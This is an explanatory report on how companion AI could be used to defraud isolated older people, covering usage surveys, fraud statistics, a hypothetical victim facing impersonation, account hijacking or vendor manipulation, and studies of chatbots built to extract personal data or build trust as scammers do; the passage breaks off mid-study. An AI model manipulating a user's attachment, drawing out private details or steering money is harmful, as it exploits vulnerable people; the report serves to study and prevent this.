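# How companion AI can be used to exploit isolated older people, and how to prevent it

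## Companion AI, its older users and the idea of an attack surface

Companion AI is a chatbot, voice service or robot designed for continuing emotional conversation with one user. It differs from an ordinary digital assistant in its continuity, because it keeps a record of what the user has told it, returns to those subjects days later, and often starts the conversation itself. Companies have sold such products to the general public for about a decade. More recently, a smaller group of firms, public agencies and care homes has begun offering them to older people, mostly as a remedy for loneliness. Some users grow attached to the companion, turn to it for comfort and would feel its loss. For a lonely person, that bond may be most of the benefit. It is also a form of influence over someone with savings, and older Americans already report losing billions of dollars a year to fraud.

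### The kinds older people meet

General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have by far the most users. Their makers built them for questions, writing and planning, so they are not strictly companion AI, but people also use them for company. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) counts a person as using an app as a companion if they open it to find company, express feelings or get reassurance. This definition also suits the study of exploitation, because a thief can target someone who relies on a chatbot for company however the app store classifies it.

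Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer a lasting character to befriend or romance. Other services call the user on an ordinary telephone, which helps people who never took to apps. Spoken conversations can be long. *Can AI Help Older Adults Age Well?*, a guide from the National Council on Aging (NCOA), describes Marvin, an 83-year-old in a Bronx senior living facility, who talks three times a week with a companion called Meela about sports, music and the 1950s. Meela's developers programmed it to encourage residents to join the facility's activities and spend time with other people.

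Companion AI also comes in devices. The best known in the United States is ElliQ, a tabletop robot from Intuition Robotics that looks like a small lamp and swivels towards the person it is talking to. According to *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024), a camera and microphone sense what is going on in the room, and an algorithm uses what it has learned about the user's personality, interests and habits to decide when to start a conversation and what to suggest. ElliQ also plays music, gives reminders and places video calls. In 2026 Washington State began paying for it through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes (Fierce Healthcare, *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ*).

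### How many use AI, and how many use it for company

Far fewer older Americans have used a chatbot for company than have used one at all. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. Among those aged 65 and over, 23% had ever used a chatbot, up from 12% in 2024 on a slightly different question, and 7% used one daily. Only 2% had turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 1% for companionship. Among adults under 30, 20% had used one for emotional support or advice and 7% for companionship.

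Surveys that ask about AI use more broadly give much higher figures, though these have little to do with companionship. The University of Michigan National Poll on Healthy Aging found in February 2025 that 55% of people over 50 had used AI they could speak or type to, including Alexa and Siri. AARP, the membership organisation for older Americans, put the figure at eight in ten for "some form of AI", according to the Massachusetts Healthy Aging Collaborative's *AARP Research Explores AI Awareness and Usage Among Older Adults* (2026).

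A third figure needs more care because it is labelled with the word "companion". Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social or emotional interactions with AI. The definition is broad enough to include amusement and entertainment, the first purposes listed in *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie, 2026). Newsday reported that adults under 50 were more than twice as likely to qualify as those 50 and over. Chen and colleagues found a higher share, 39.3%, among 427 people over 60 in the Chinese city of Guangzhou, but their sample was not random, so the figure describes only the respondents.

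Pew's 1% is the best estimate for the United States, but it is rough. In a population of some 60 million, it would mean around 600,000 people. It may miss some users because Pew asked about "AI chatbots like ChatGPT", and someone with a talking lamp might well answer no. Public programmes place these lamps with people who live alone, so isolated people are probably more common among device owners than any national average suggests.

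### What users gain

The most quoted evidence comes from New York, where the state's Office for the Aging has supplied the ElliQ robot to older residents since 2022. Among 107 people who had kept the robot for at least 30 days, 95% reported a decline in loneliness. Mikhail (2025), in *The reality of AI's promise to curb older adults' loneliness*, correctly described this as the vast majority of users. LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers, wrote instead that the robot had "reduced loneliness by 95%", but the percentage doesn't show how large the decline was.

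Broadbent and colleagues also report a survey of 173 users across several American and Canadian programmes, in which 80% agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them and 74% called their quality of life better or very much better. These results are self-reported, and there was no comparison group. Respondents had also used the robot on more days than non-respondents. ElliQ itself asked the questions, so users who were fond of the robot were telling it whether it had helped. Intuition Robotics' chief executive, Dor Skuler, co-wrote the paper, which calls for randomised trials. The wording of questions also affects the results. In the company's Washington pilot, 95% of participants reported reduced loneliness, but only 43% said that ElliQ's presence and its links to family and services left them feeling safer, less lonely and less anxious.

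The users' accounts still have some value. Fortune (2023) interviewed Elicati, a New York woman whose husband of 65 years had died the previous November. She doubted she could have got through the months of grief without her robot, ElliQ. When she fell in her TV room, ElliQ responded to her call by phoning a neighbour and then her daughter.

The controlled evidence comes from Japan. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports a trial with 73 lonely people over 65 who lived alone in and around Tokyo, with an average age of 82. Half received a small talking robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks and half received nothing. On a questionnaire scored from 20 to 80, loneliness fell by 3.7 points with the robot and by 0.6 without it. The difference of 3.1 points is statistically significant (confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9), but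 it is smaller than the 7 points that the researchers considered meaningful and had planned the trial around. The participants also knew which group they were in when they scored their own loneliness. Trained human operators, not AI, wrote the robot's replies, working in shifts around the clock. The trial is good evidence that an attentive voice in the house helps, but it provides little evidence about whether software can supply the attention.

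Reviews of the wider literature suggest modest effects. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) pooled eight randomised trials with 611 participants and found a small reduction in depression. It found no significant effect on loneliness, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or a large harm. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) found mild to moderate improvements in both depression and loneliness. However, it could only compare people before and after, so its results include any change that would have happened anyway. Only one of its 17 studies used a large language model, the technology behind today's chatbots.

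The benefit is probably real for some users but small on average, and it has hardly been tested beyond three or four months. It may be greatest for people with the least human contact. In a follow-up analysis, *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, Murayama and Takase (2026) found larger improvements among participants who had the least social contact beforehand. They caution that the analysis was exploratory and cannot show that the robot caused the improvements. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Guangzhou, where people who used AI for companionship were less lonely than non-users, most clearly when their human ties were weak. Among the users, however, those who depended more on the AI were lonelier. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it cannot show whether the dependence or the loneliness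 came first.

The same people have the fewest visitors. Walter Boot, a psychologist of ageing at Weill Cornell Medicine, pointed out to Mikhail that a human visitor sees the house and whether something is wrong with the person in it. A visitor might also ask about an odd bank transfer.

### The attack surface

In computer security, a system's attack surface is the set of points where an outsider could try to get in. For companion AI, the term must also cover the user, since someone who cannot break the software may still be able to persuade the person. Here it means all the points at which someone could gain influence over an AI companion or the person who relies on it. Mapping it involves asking what is worth taking, who wants it, where they can get in, and what the user trusts.

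The obvious targets are the user's savings, house and will. Personal information is also worth taking because it makes these easier to reach. In the Elon survey, 39% of companion users said they occasionally tell AI things they would not tell other people. Devices can also collect information that users never chose to disclose. According to Fierce Healthcare, newer ElliQ software estimates how well a person manages everyday tasks and detects changes in behaviour, so that clinicians can step in early. A swindler could use the same data to identify people whose judgement is slipping. This risk is inferred from what the data contain, not from a documented theft.

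Those who might want these things differ in how much access they already have. A stranger has none and must fake or steal it. A relative or paid carer may have set the device up and may still know the password. The vendor already holds the conversations, the profile and the power to change what the companion says, and it needs revenue. Its paying customer is often someone other than the user. In the programmes that Broadbent and colleagues describe, the older people paid nothing, and Skuler told Fierce Healthcare that the company had to shift its pitch from how ElliQ benefits older adults to how it benefits a health plan or payer. This isn't improper, but it means the vendor has to secure more than the user's satisfaction.

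An attacker can reach the user through the account login, any app for family or carers, the contact list, the vendor's staff or the software updates, which ElliQ receives every three to four weeks. Features that make a companion useful often add more ways in. In the Japanese trial, relatives could type a message on a smartphone and the robot would say it aloud, so it used the same friendly voice for the words of relatives, several operators and a preset programme. An attacker can also bypass the product by contacting the user directly and claiming to be the companion.

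Trust is the hardest of the four to map because it attaches to things the user can perceive, such as a name, a voice and shared memories, none of which shows who is in control. Among the companion users Elon surveyed, 31% considered the AI a friend, 36% agreed that it cares about their well-being, and 41% had used it to explore major financial questions such as investments or big purchases. The sample covers adults of all ages, so the shares among people over 65 may differ. Still, asking a companion about money is evidently not unusual, and a user who does it regularly would have no reason to be startled when the subject comes up.

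There are three routes of attack. In impersonation, a bot poses as a person, or a person or program poses as the user's own companion. In hijacking, someone gains control of the account, settings, memory or data of a companion the user already trusts. In vendor manipulation, the company that runs the companion uses the user's attachment for its own gain and against the user's interests. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old, died after falling on his way to meet a chatbot he believed was a woman, though nobody was after his money.

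### Ruth: an invented case

Ruth is a hypothetical user, and applying the same facts about her to each route makes the routes easier to compare. She is 82, widowed and living alone, with mild memory loss. She has talked to her AI companion every day for 14 months. She has $310,000 in savings, and one day a familiar voice urges her to move $40,000 of it, about 13%. The Japanese trial and the review by Satake and colleagues both excluded people with cognitive impairment, which means much of the evidence of benefit comes from people unlike her in this respect.

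| | Who is behind the urging | Is it her real companion? | Is her account under proper control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | A criminal imitating the companion | No | Yes |
| Version B | Someone who controls her account | Yes | No |
| Version C | The vendor, promoting a partner's product | Yes | Yes |

The three versions could sound identical to Ruth, but they call for different defences. A reliable way to tell the real companion from a copy would expose the criminal in version A. It wouldn't help in version B, where a stranger or a nephew is steering the real companion, but better account security would. Neither defence would help in version C, because the product is doing what its owner intends. Protection there has to come from rules on how a vendor may use her attachment to the companion, or from somebody outside the conversation, such as her bank.

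## Which older people are defrauded, and what isolation adds

The $40,000 at stake in Ruth's case is close to the average loss that older Americans report to the FBI. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), people aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints of internet crime in 2025 and reported losing $7.7 billion, or about $38,500 per complaint. Complaints rose 37% in a year and losses 59%. The FBI has no category for companion AI, so the figures can't show how many of these victims used it. They indicate how much fraud its potential users already face.

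### How much older people lose

Losses vary widely among older victims. The FTC (2025), the federal consumer protection agency, put the median loss in 2024 at $900 among people over 60 and $1,650 among those over 80. In 2025, the 6% of older victims who lost $100,000 or more accounted for 70% of the age group's reported losses, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). Ruth's $40,000 loss would be far larger than the typical victim's.

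Older people lose the most money to fake investments. In 2025 they made 16,926 complaints about them to the FBI and reported losing $3.5 billion, or about $208,000 per complaint. They reported losing a further $584 million to romance and other confidence frauds. Romance-baiting, in which a criminal builds affection or friendship over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment, could be counted under either category, so neither total measures how much older people lost to criminals who first won their affection. Older victims mentioned AI in 3,143 complaints, with losses of $352 million. The FBI thinks many investment victims don't realise how far AI was involved.

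Official totals also miss most fraud. Older people reported about $3 billion in losses to the FTC in 2025, a separate count from the FBI's. The FTC estimates the true cost at between a little over $13 billion and $119.5 billion (Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*).

The FTC's method, published with its 2024 figures, explains why the range is so wide. A study compared customer records from nine of the agency's fraud cases with the complaints it received. About 2% of victims complained in cases with an average loss under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases with a higher average. Scaling up the reported losses by those rates gives $81.5 billion for older people in 2024. But none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, and losses of that size make up 93% of all the money reported. If all losses that large were reported to the authorities, the total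 would be $10.1 billion. Nearly all of the gap between the two estimates depends on whether about $5 billion in large losses is counted once or multiplied by fifteen.

Neither end of the range is very believable. The high estimate applies a reporting rate to losses whose actual reporting rate nobody has measured. The low estimate assumes that everyone who loses $10,000 reports it, although the Senate Aging Committee's *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026) lists embarrassment, confusion and a belief that nothing can be done among the reasons victims stay silent. A better figure may not come soon, since the FBI disagreed with recommendations from GAO, the audit office of Congress, on developing a government-wide estimate.

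### More often, or more each time?

Older people seem to lose money to fraud less often than younger people, but they lose more when it happens. After adjusting for population size, the FTC found that people over 60 reported losing money at a lower rate in 2024 than people aged 18 to 59. About 74% of the older group's fraud reports described attempts in which they lost no money, yet they were nearly twice as likely to report a six-figure loss. Reports are an imperfect guide, since older people may be more willing to report a scam they spotted. Still, *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults* (Shang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 21 studies and also found no evidence that older people are more common among victims of online fraud. Older people's larger losses are surely due in part to wealth, because people with more savings have more to lose.

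Older people were five times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to fake technical support and 39% more likely to report losing it to a romance scam. They were less likely to report losses to fake investments, even though they lost the most money overall to these. Among people over 80, the costliest frauds still began with a telephone call. Some companion services also reach their users by telephone.

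In the FTC data, someone else, such as an adult child or a carer, filed about 16% of the reports for people aged 80 and over. The median loss in these third-party reports was $6,000, far above the median for the whole age group. Relatives may step in mainly when the loss is large. A person with no such relative has nobody to file a report for them, so official figures probably undercount isolated people's losses more than other people's.

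### What predicts fraud

Complaints come only from people who have already noticed a fraud, so they can't show who is likely to be defrauded next. A survey that returns to the same people can do better. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) used the Health and Retirement Study, which has followed a large national sample of older Americans since 1992. The share of respondents who said they had been a victim of fraud in the past five years was 5.0% in 2008 and 10.2% in 2022.

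The doubling is probably real in some sense, but the question was vague. Respondents had to decide whether a failed attempt made them a victim, and they were not asked what kind of fraud they meant or how much they had lost. If scam calls and messages became much more common over those 14 years, some of the increase could reflect attempts that cost people nothing. The survey also omitted the question between 2012 and 2020, so it can't show when the rise happened.

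The study's main result is that people who scored higher on the Perceived Financial Vulnerability Scale in 2018 were more likely to report fraud in 2022. The scale, which only some participants completed, has six questions about people's awareness of their own finances and their psychological vulnerability over money. Scores run from 6 to 18, and each additional point multiplied the odds of reporting fraud by 1.62 (confidence interval 1.25 to 2.15), after adjustment for age, sex, race, education and income. Two of the 103 people with the lowest scores later reported fraud, compared with 12 of the 96 with the highest scores, so most high scorers reported none. None of the demographic characteristics predicted fraud.

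That last finding rests on only 19 reports of fraud among 304 people, whose average age was 62. With so few cases, the confidence interval for sex runs from women having half the odds of men to having four times the odds. The study therefore can't show whether sex matters, or whether income or education does. Few participants can have been near Ruth's age, so it is also weak evidence about whether risk rises in the eighties. An earlier study that Leguizamon and colleagues cite did find that more education and more depressive symptoms predicted fraud over four years.

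The result for the scale itself is more persuasive, because people answered the questions before the fraud happened and the researchers excluded anyone who reported a fraud from before 2018. It suggests that people's own sense of their financial situation can indicate risk that their age and income do not. But seven predictors are a lot for 19 cases, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a bigger sample.

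### Loneliness and isolation are different risks

Fraud depends partly on the victim's vulnerability over money, but also on a criminal making contact and nobody stepping in. Criminologists describe this with routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979. In this theory, a crime becomes likely when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. A guardian is anyone or anything that could prevent the crime, such as a neighbour or a lock in the case of burglary. For fraud, it might be a daughter who asks about a withdrawal or a bank clerk who asks what the money is for.

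The theory distinguishes loneliness from isolation, which people often treat as the same condition. Loneliness is the feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants. It can make a person a more suitable target because they welcome contact from a stranger. Isolation here means having no one who would notice a fraud, so it removes the guardian. A widower who lives with his son's family can be lonely and still have people around who would spot a fraud, while a woman who enjoys her own company might lose her savings without anyone finding out for six months.

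Companion AI may ease loneliness a little, but it does not provide a guardian unless it is designed to detect trouble and alert another person. It might make isolation worse if a user who feels less lonely stops ringing the people who would have noticed trouble. No study described here has tested this.

DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested both parts of the theory in *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*. They surveyed 823 people over 60, with an average age of 78, from households that had recently sent money to mail scammers. Each additional point on a three-point loneliness scale was associated with 46% more incidents of fraud in the past year. People who would struggle to find $2,000 in an emergency reported 30% more incidents than those who could, so frequent victims are not necessarily the wealthy ones who account for most of the money lost. Entering sweepstakes, answering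 unknown callers and buying lottery tickets were also associated with more fraud, but age was not.

The guardians made no measurable difference either. People who lived with others reported as many incidents as people who lived alone, and frequent contact with friends and family had no clear effect. If anything, those who asked people they trusted for advice about money reported slightly more fraud. DeLiema and colleagues suggest that victims may hide the offers from their families, often because the scammer has told them to, or that trusted friends sometimes introduce the fraud themselves.

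The result may also reflect how the sample was selected, which would make it less discouraging. Every household had already paid a scammer, so a mother whose daughter stopped the first payment would never have entered the study. The survey can therefore show that ordinary company did little to reduce repeated fraud among known victims, but not whether it prevents a first fraud. Living with someone is also a crude measure of guardianship, since a housemate may know nothing about the other person's bank account.

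### What people do, and what they report

That survey chose its households from a record of what people had done, which is rare in this field. US postal inspectors had intercepted envelopes on their way to addresses where scammers collected payments, and the researchers used the return addresses to identify the households. The first list had 16,903 usable addresses, but only 2,857 were distinct, so each household had posted an average of about six payments in roughly a year and a half.

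Yet when the researchers asked about the past 12 months, more than a third of respondents reported no fraud. Some of the payments may have been made earlier, and someone else in the household may have filled in the form. Other respondents probably forgot or were ashamed to say. Some may also not have known they were victims. The Senate Aging Committee describes an FBI operation that contacted more than 8,100 people identified from complaint data as current victims of cryptocurrency fraud, 77% of whom did not know they were being defrauded. Surveys such as the Health and Retirement Study can count only the frauds that people recognise and are willing to mention.

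In a smaller field experiment that DeLiema and colleagues cite, researchers posed as invented people and used automated messages to keep online scammers talking. The scammers preferred to engage with an older widow over the younger characters. This is direct evidence of how offenders choose a target, and it doesn't depend on any victim's memory, but it can't show how often real widows pay.

### When support helps

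Feeling supported by people may matter more than having them around. Weissberger (2024), in *Age Modifies the Interactive Effect of Loneliness and Social Support*, surveyed 342 Israelis over 60 who lived in the community and had no diagnosed cognitive impairment. Participants rated their loneliness and how much they could rely on family, friends and a "special person", and completed a 17-question scale of vulnerability to financial exploitation.

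Lonelier people scored as more vulnerable, but the link was weaker among those who felt well supported. Each additional point of loneliness was associated with 1.83 more points of vulnerability among people who felt poorly supported, compared with 0.92 among those who felt well supported. The effect of support also grew with age. Support made no detectable difference to this link around age 66 and made the most difference around 81. Among the oldest participants with strong support, loneliness no longer had a statistically significant association with vulnerability. Weissberger had expected support to matter more with age, reasoning that poorer health and greater dependence make good relationships more valuable late in life.

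The finding is encouraging for anyone trying to protect an 82-year-old woman, but it calls for some caution. The study scored participants' vulnerability but didn't measure whether they had lost money. The vulnerability scale also includes questions about strained relationships and whether anyone might want to take the person's money, so someone unhappy with their family could score badly both on that scale and on the measures of loneliness and support. The interaction between loneliness and support explained only 1.4% of the variation in vulnerability scores, and the further effect of age explained 1.1%. Participants took the survey only once, and research assistants recruited them through personal contacts, which is a poor way to find truly isolated people.

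It also measured support as the participants perceived it. A devoted user of a companion product might well feel that a "special person" is there when needed, but we don't know whether that feeling would protect them as human support seems to. A companion could help if support works by making people feel less needy, but if it works because a friend asks what the transfer is for, a companion that never asks would leave the user as exposed as before.

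*Who's at Risk and Why?* (Hu, Andrade and Chen, 2025), an analysis of 8,151 people aged 57 and over in China, found that socially active people encountered more fraud but lost less money to it. This fits the theory, since an active social life brings more offers, including fraudulent ones, but may also bring people who can talk someone out of sending the money. These opposing effects might also explain why simple counts of social contact, like those in the American postal survey, showed no protective effect.

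### Memory and judgement

Researchers disagree about how much mild memory loss like Ruth's increases the risk of being defrauded. Shang and colleagues report that more than 60% of the studies on susceptibility to fraud attributed it to cognitive decline. One found a moderate correlation of −0.30 between overall cognition and susceptibility, meaning that people with poorer cognition tended to be easier to deceive. Other researchers object that laboratory tests overstate the problem, because older people draw on experience in daily life and may become more cautious as they notice their memory slipping.

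Hu and colleagues' results help reconcile the two views. People with better memory for events encountered more fraud, perhaps because they were out in the world more, while people with better general mental functioning lost less. Impairment may therefore increase people's losses from fraud more than their chance of encountering it.

The people whose impairment puts them at greatest risk are also the hardest to study. Weissberger excluded anyone with a known cognitive condition. DeLiema and colleagues did not test cognition, and they acknowledge that people with severe impairment may not have answered the survey. There is good reason to expect that someone like Ruth, who is both impaired and alone, is at higher risk, but there is no reliable estimate of how much higher.

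### Fraud also isolates its victims

Most of the evidence linking loneliness to fraud comes from surveys that measured both at once, so either could cause the other. A person who has lost savings to someone they loved or trusted has reason to withdraw from other people. In the research that Shang and colleagues reviewed, victims often suffered depression, anger and shame. Leguizamon and colleagues cite studies that treat exploitation as an early risk factor for social, psychological and cognitive decline.

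Some fraudsters deliberately isolate their victims before taking any money. The Senate Aging Committee describes long investment frauds in which the criminal first cultivates a romance or friendship, then tells the victim to keep it from their family and presents the secrecy as a sign of intimacy or financial sophistication. In routine activity theory, this is the offender removing the guardian. Even a victim with a large, affectionate family can become isolated within weeks, at least in matters of money. An investigator who arrives afterwards would find a secretive, lonely person and might wrongly conclude that loneliness led to the fraud.

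Some evidence suggests that loneliness can precede fraud. Weissberger cites a study in which loneliness and dissatisfaction with relationships predicted a rise in vulnerability to exploitation over the following six months. Another study found that lonely people were more open to persuasion, and that this openness statistically accounted for some of their vulnerability to fraud. But both studies measured vulnerability, and neither followed people through an actual fraud. Loneliness and fraud probably form a loop, in which loneliness makes the first fraud easier and the fraud leaves the victim lonelier. Hu and colleagues found that people who had been defrauded before tended to have greater exposure to further fraud and greater losses. Such a loop would produce this pattern, but so could criminals returning to people who have paid before.

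Some isolated older people may turn to a companion AI partly because they have already been defrauded. A higher rate of past fraud among companion users would therefore not show that companions cause fraud.

### When the guardian is the thief

Routine activity theory works less well when the offender is also the person best placed to protect the victim. Weissberger notes that financial exploitation most often involves a relative or someone else the older person knows. The FBI and FTC totals come mainly from complaints about scams, which strangers usually commit. A relative who is stealing from an older person is unlikely to file a complaint on that person's behalf, so the $7.7 billion is a poor guide to how much older people lose within their own families.

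Broader estimates include exploitation by people the victim trusts, but they vary widely. Leguizamon and colleagues cite estimates that 5% to 17% of people over 60 suffer some form of financial exploitation in a given year. For fraud by strangers alone, DeLiema and colleagues cite a pooled estimate of 5.4% of older people a year, or about one in 18, which they consider too low. The underlying studies used different definitions and populations, so subtracting one figure from the other would not show how many older people are exploited by relatives.

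Dependence makes this kind of exploitation easier. Someone who can no longer drive, read a statement or manage a password needs help, and the helper gains access to their finances. Weissberger's scale includes questions about who manages the person's money day to day and how satisfied they are with the arrangement, because exploitation can look like help from outside. A carer who visits every morning may be the only person who would notice $40,000 missing, and so the only one who could take it undetected.

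A safeguard that sends every warning to "the family" would protect Ruth from a stranger. But if her nephew is steering the companion, as he may be in version B, he would learn from the warnings when someone had become suspicious. Any system that relies on a guardian therefore needs more than one, and Ruth herself should choose at least one who has no access to her money.

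## How attachment to a chatbot turns into compliance

In all three versions of Ruth's case, she has to move the $40,000 herself, so whoever is behind the familiar voice needs her agreement. Her attachment to the companion could help them get it. The likely route starts with her confiding in the companion, because it is always there and remembers what she has told it. She comes to feel that it understands her, then starts to rely on its judgement, and eventually it asks her for something. No study described here follows anyone through all of these steps with a companion they know to be an AI. Researchers have mostly tested the steps separately, and often on people much younger than Ruth.

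### Always there, and apparently attentive

Some older people turn to chatbots for emotional support because they can reach one at any time. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Designing with Tensions*, interviewed 18 people aged 50 to 77 who used chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini in this way. Several turned to the chatbot late at night, when their friends were asleep. A 76-year-old woman who lived alone worried that other people might not be free to talk, but said AI "is always available". Others didn't want to burden a son or a friend with the same troubles again. The researchers recruited only people who already used chatbots for emotional support, so the interviews can't show how common this is.

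De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that an AI companion's constant availability matters because it comes with apparent empathy and little criticism. Pets and treasured objects are always there but can't reply with apparent empathy, and human friends can but aren't always there. In one survey that De Freitas cites, users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. That survey did not focus on older users.

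The details a chatbot remembers seem to matter less than one might expect. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The participants knew it was an AI. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal, and gave only some versions access to earlier conversations. The sample matched the adult population, so it included older people, but the results given here are averages for all ages.

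Participants easily noticed the memory, rating it 84 out of 100 when the chatbot had it and 33 when it didn't. Yet memory mostly had no detectable effect on how attached they became. Warmth even made chatbots seem to have memory when they didn't. Among people whose chatbot remembered nothing, the warm versions seemed 13 points more personalised than the cold ones. An impostor might therefore need to know less about Ruth than she would assume. But four weeks is short, and 14 months of shared stories could well have a greater effect.

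### What users confide

People seem to find it easy to confide in a chatbot, whatever its manner. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants across all versions of the chatbot rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100, well above every other sign of attachment. Warmth added only 2.5 points. The topic mattered more. People assigned to discuss emotional and personal matters were more comfortable disclosing than those assigned to discuss politics, and the gap grew from 4 points in the first week to 9 in the fourth.

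Isolation may add to this. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI and found that those with smaller social networks disclosed more to their chatbots and were more likely to use them mainly for company. Disclosure also rose very slightly with age. These findings are correlations, and network size, age and the other characteristics measured together explained only about 3% of the variation in disclosure.

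The interviews by Shi and colleagues suggest why an older person might confide in software. A 75-year-old man said people want to save face as they get older and would be embarrassed to tell a neighbour their problems. The woman who valued AI's availability also felt sure it would not pass on her secrets. That confidence is misplaced if a relative or a thief can open the account.

Operators can also instruct a chatbot to collect personal information. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to talk to one of 12 chatbots. Some were ordinary, and the researchers had instructed the rest to draw out personal details. More than 90% of people who talked to the malicious versions disclosed personal details, compared with 24% of people who received a voluntary form before chatting. The comparison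 slightly overstates the chatbots' effect, because a form is easier to skip than a question in the middle of a conversation.

Some of the malicious chatbots asked for personal information bluntly or gave useful answers first, while others offered sympathy and reassurance. The sympathetic ones collected less information than the blunter ones, though still more than the ordinary chatbots. But participants trusted them as much as the ordinary chatbots and seldom lied to them. Of the 40 people the researchers caught giving false details about themselves, 33 had talked to a blunter chatbot and four to a sympathetic one. A thief might well prefer to get less information if it is accurate and the victim suspects nothing.

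The participants were aged 19 to 75, with an average of 37, and each had a single conversation. They most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health or income. The experiment shows that people are less guarded with an unfamiliar chatbot when it is sympathetic, but not how much an 82-year-old would tell one she has talked to every day for a year.

### Feeling understood

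Participants who talked to warm versions of the chatbot scored 10 points higher on feeling understood than those who talked to cold ones, the largest effect of warmth on any sign of attachment that Kirk and colleagues measured. Over the month, this feeling faded by nearly 2 points a week, while sadness when conversations ended grew by about the same amount. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Attachment can apparently persist even as some of what created it fades, so a user who complains about her companion may still be influenced by it.

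Older people may be less receptive than younger people to chatbots that act like companions. *CompanionSim* (2026) compared how the younger and older halves of an American sample reacted to simulated chatbots. When a chatbot behaved like a companion, the older half liked it less and had less confidence in its competence, while the younger half showed no significant change. Claims by the chatbot about its relationship with the user consistently reduced trust. The older half of the sample may not have been very old, and participants were judging an unfamiliar chatbot, but the result is a reason not to assume that age makes people more susceptible to friendly software.

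It also fits the British trial, where people became most attached to moderately warm versions and the warmest ones put them off. A companion that declares its devotion every morning is therefore unlikely to be the one that gains the most influence over Ruth.

### From comfort to advice

Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, acted on its advice or used its information. Talking about emotional matters raised reliance by 9 points, and that gap widened over the month. Warmth raised it by 3 points, even though people rated the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones. This is worrying if someone else controls the advice.

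An older person who relies on a chatbot could also stop turning to the people who might spot a fraud. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants sought advice from a chatbot for a week. Afterwards they were more comfortable asking a chatbot than a friend or an expert, by more than half a standard deviation in each case. With two of the three versions tested, they also became less comfortable asking people. If the same happened to Ruth, she would be less likely to mention the transfer to anyone who could question it. Routine activity theory calls such people guardians, and Ruth could lose their protection even if nobody told her to keep the transfer secret.

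The older people in the interviews resisted the idea that they would obey a chatbot. A 76-year-old man treated its suggestions as "opinion only", and others insisted that the final decision was theirs. They most disliked being steered, but they were generally happy with suggestions that left them a choice. A skilled manipulator would probably make suggestions of that kind.

People may also follow advice they said they would refuse. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) describes people who used a chatbot for computer security tasks. Most of those who distrusted it still followed at least one piece of its bad advice. They were completing tasks for researchers on an unfamiliar subject, which probably made them more compliant than they would be with their own savings. But a person who needs help may follow advice they doubt because they have no better guidance.

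### The romance-baiting study

One experiment did include both a relationship and a later request, although its participants thought they were talking to people. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) first interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in South-East Asia between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and 30 held more senior or specialist roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. They also interviewed five victims.

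According to the insiders, low-level workers contact strangers and build their trust, then senior staff take over for the final stage, the fake investment. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% did this early work, following scripts and playbooks. That share may not hold for the whole industry.

Workers looked for people who had money and seemed easy to manipulate, and treated loneliness as one sign. Within the first few conversations, they had to learn a target's family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. Ruth's AI companion would already have much of this information.

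From late 2024, the interviews also covered AI. All 34 insiders interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Trafficked workers still cost less than the models, and the syndicates trusted only their most skilled people with the final stage. Gressel and colleagues expected the workers' cost advantage to disappear as model prices fell.

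The researchers then tested whether AI could build trust on its own. Of the 32 volunteers who enrolled, mostly from a university community, 22 finished. The volunteers believed they were in a study of online relationships and that both of their chat partners were human, but one was an AI. For seven days, the volunteers texted each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. Both partners followed a plan based on scam playbooks but kept the relationship to friendship. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

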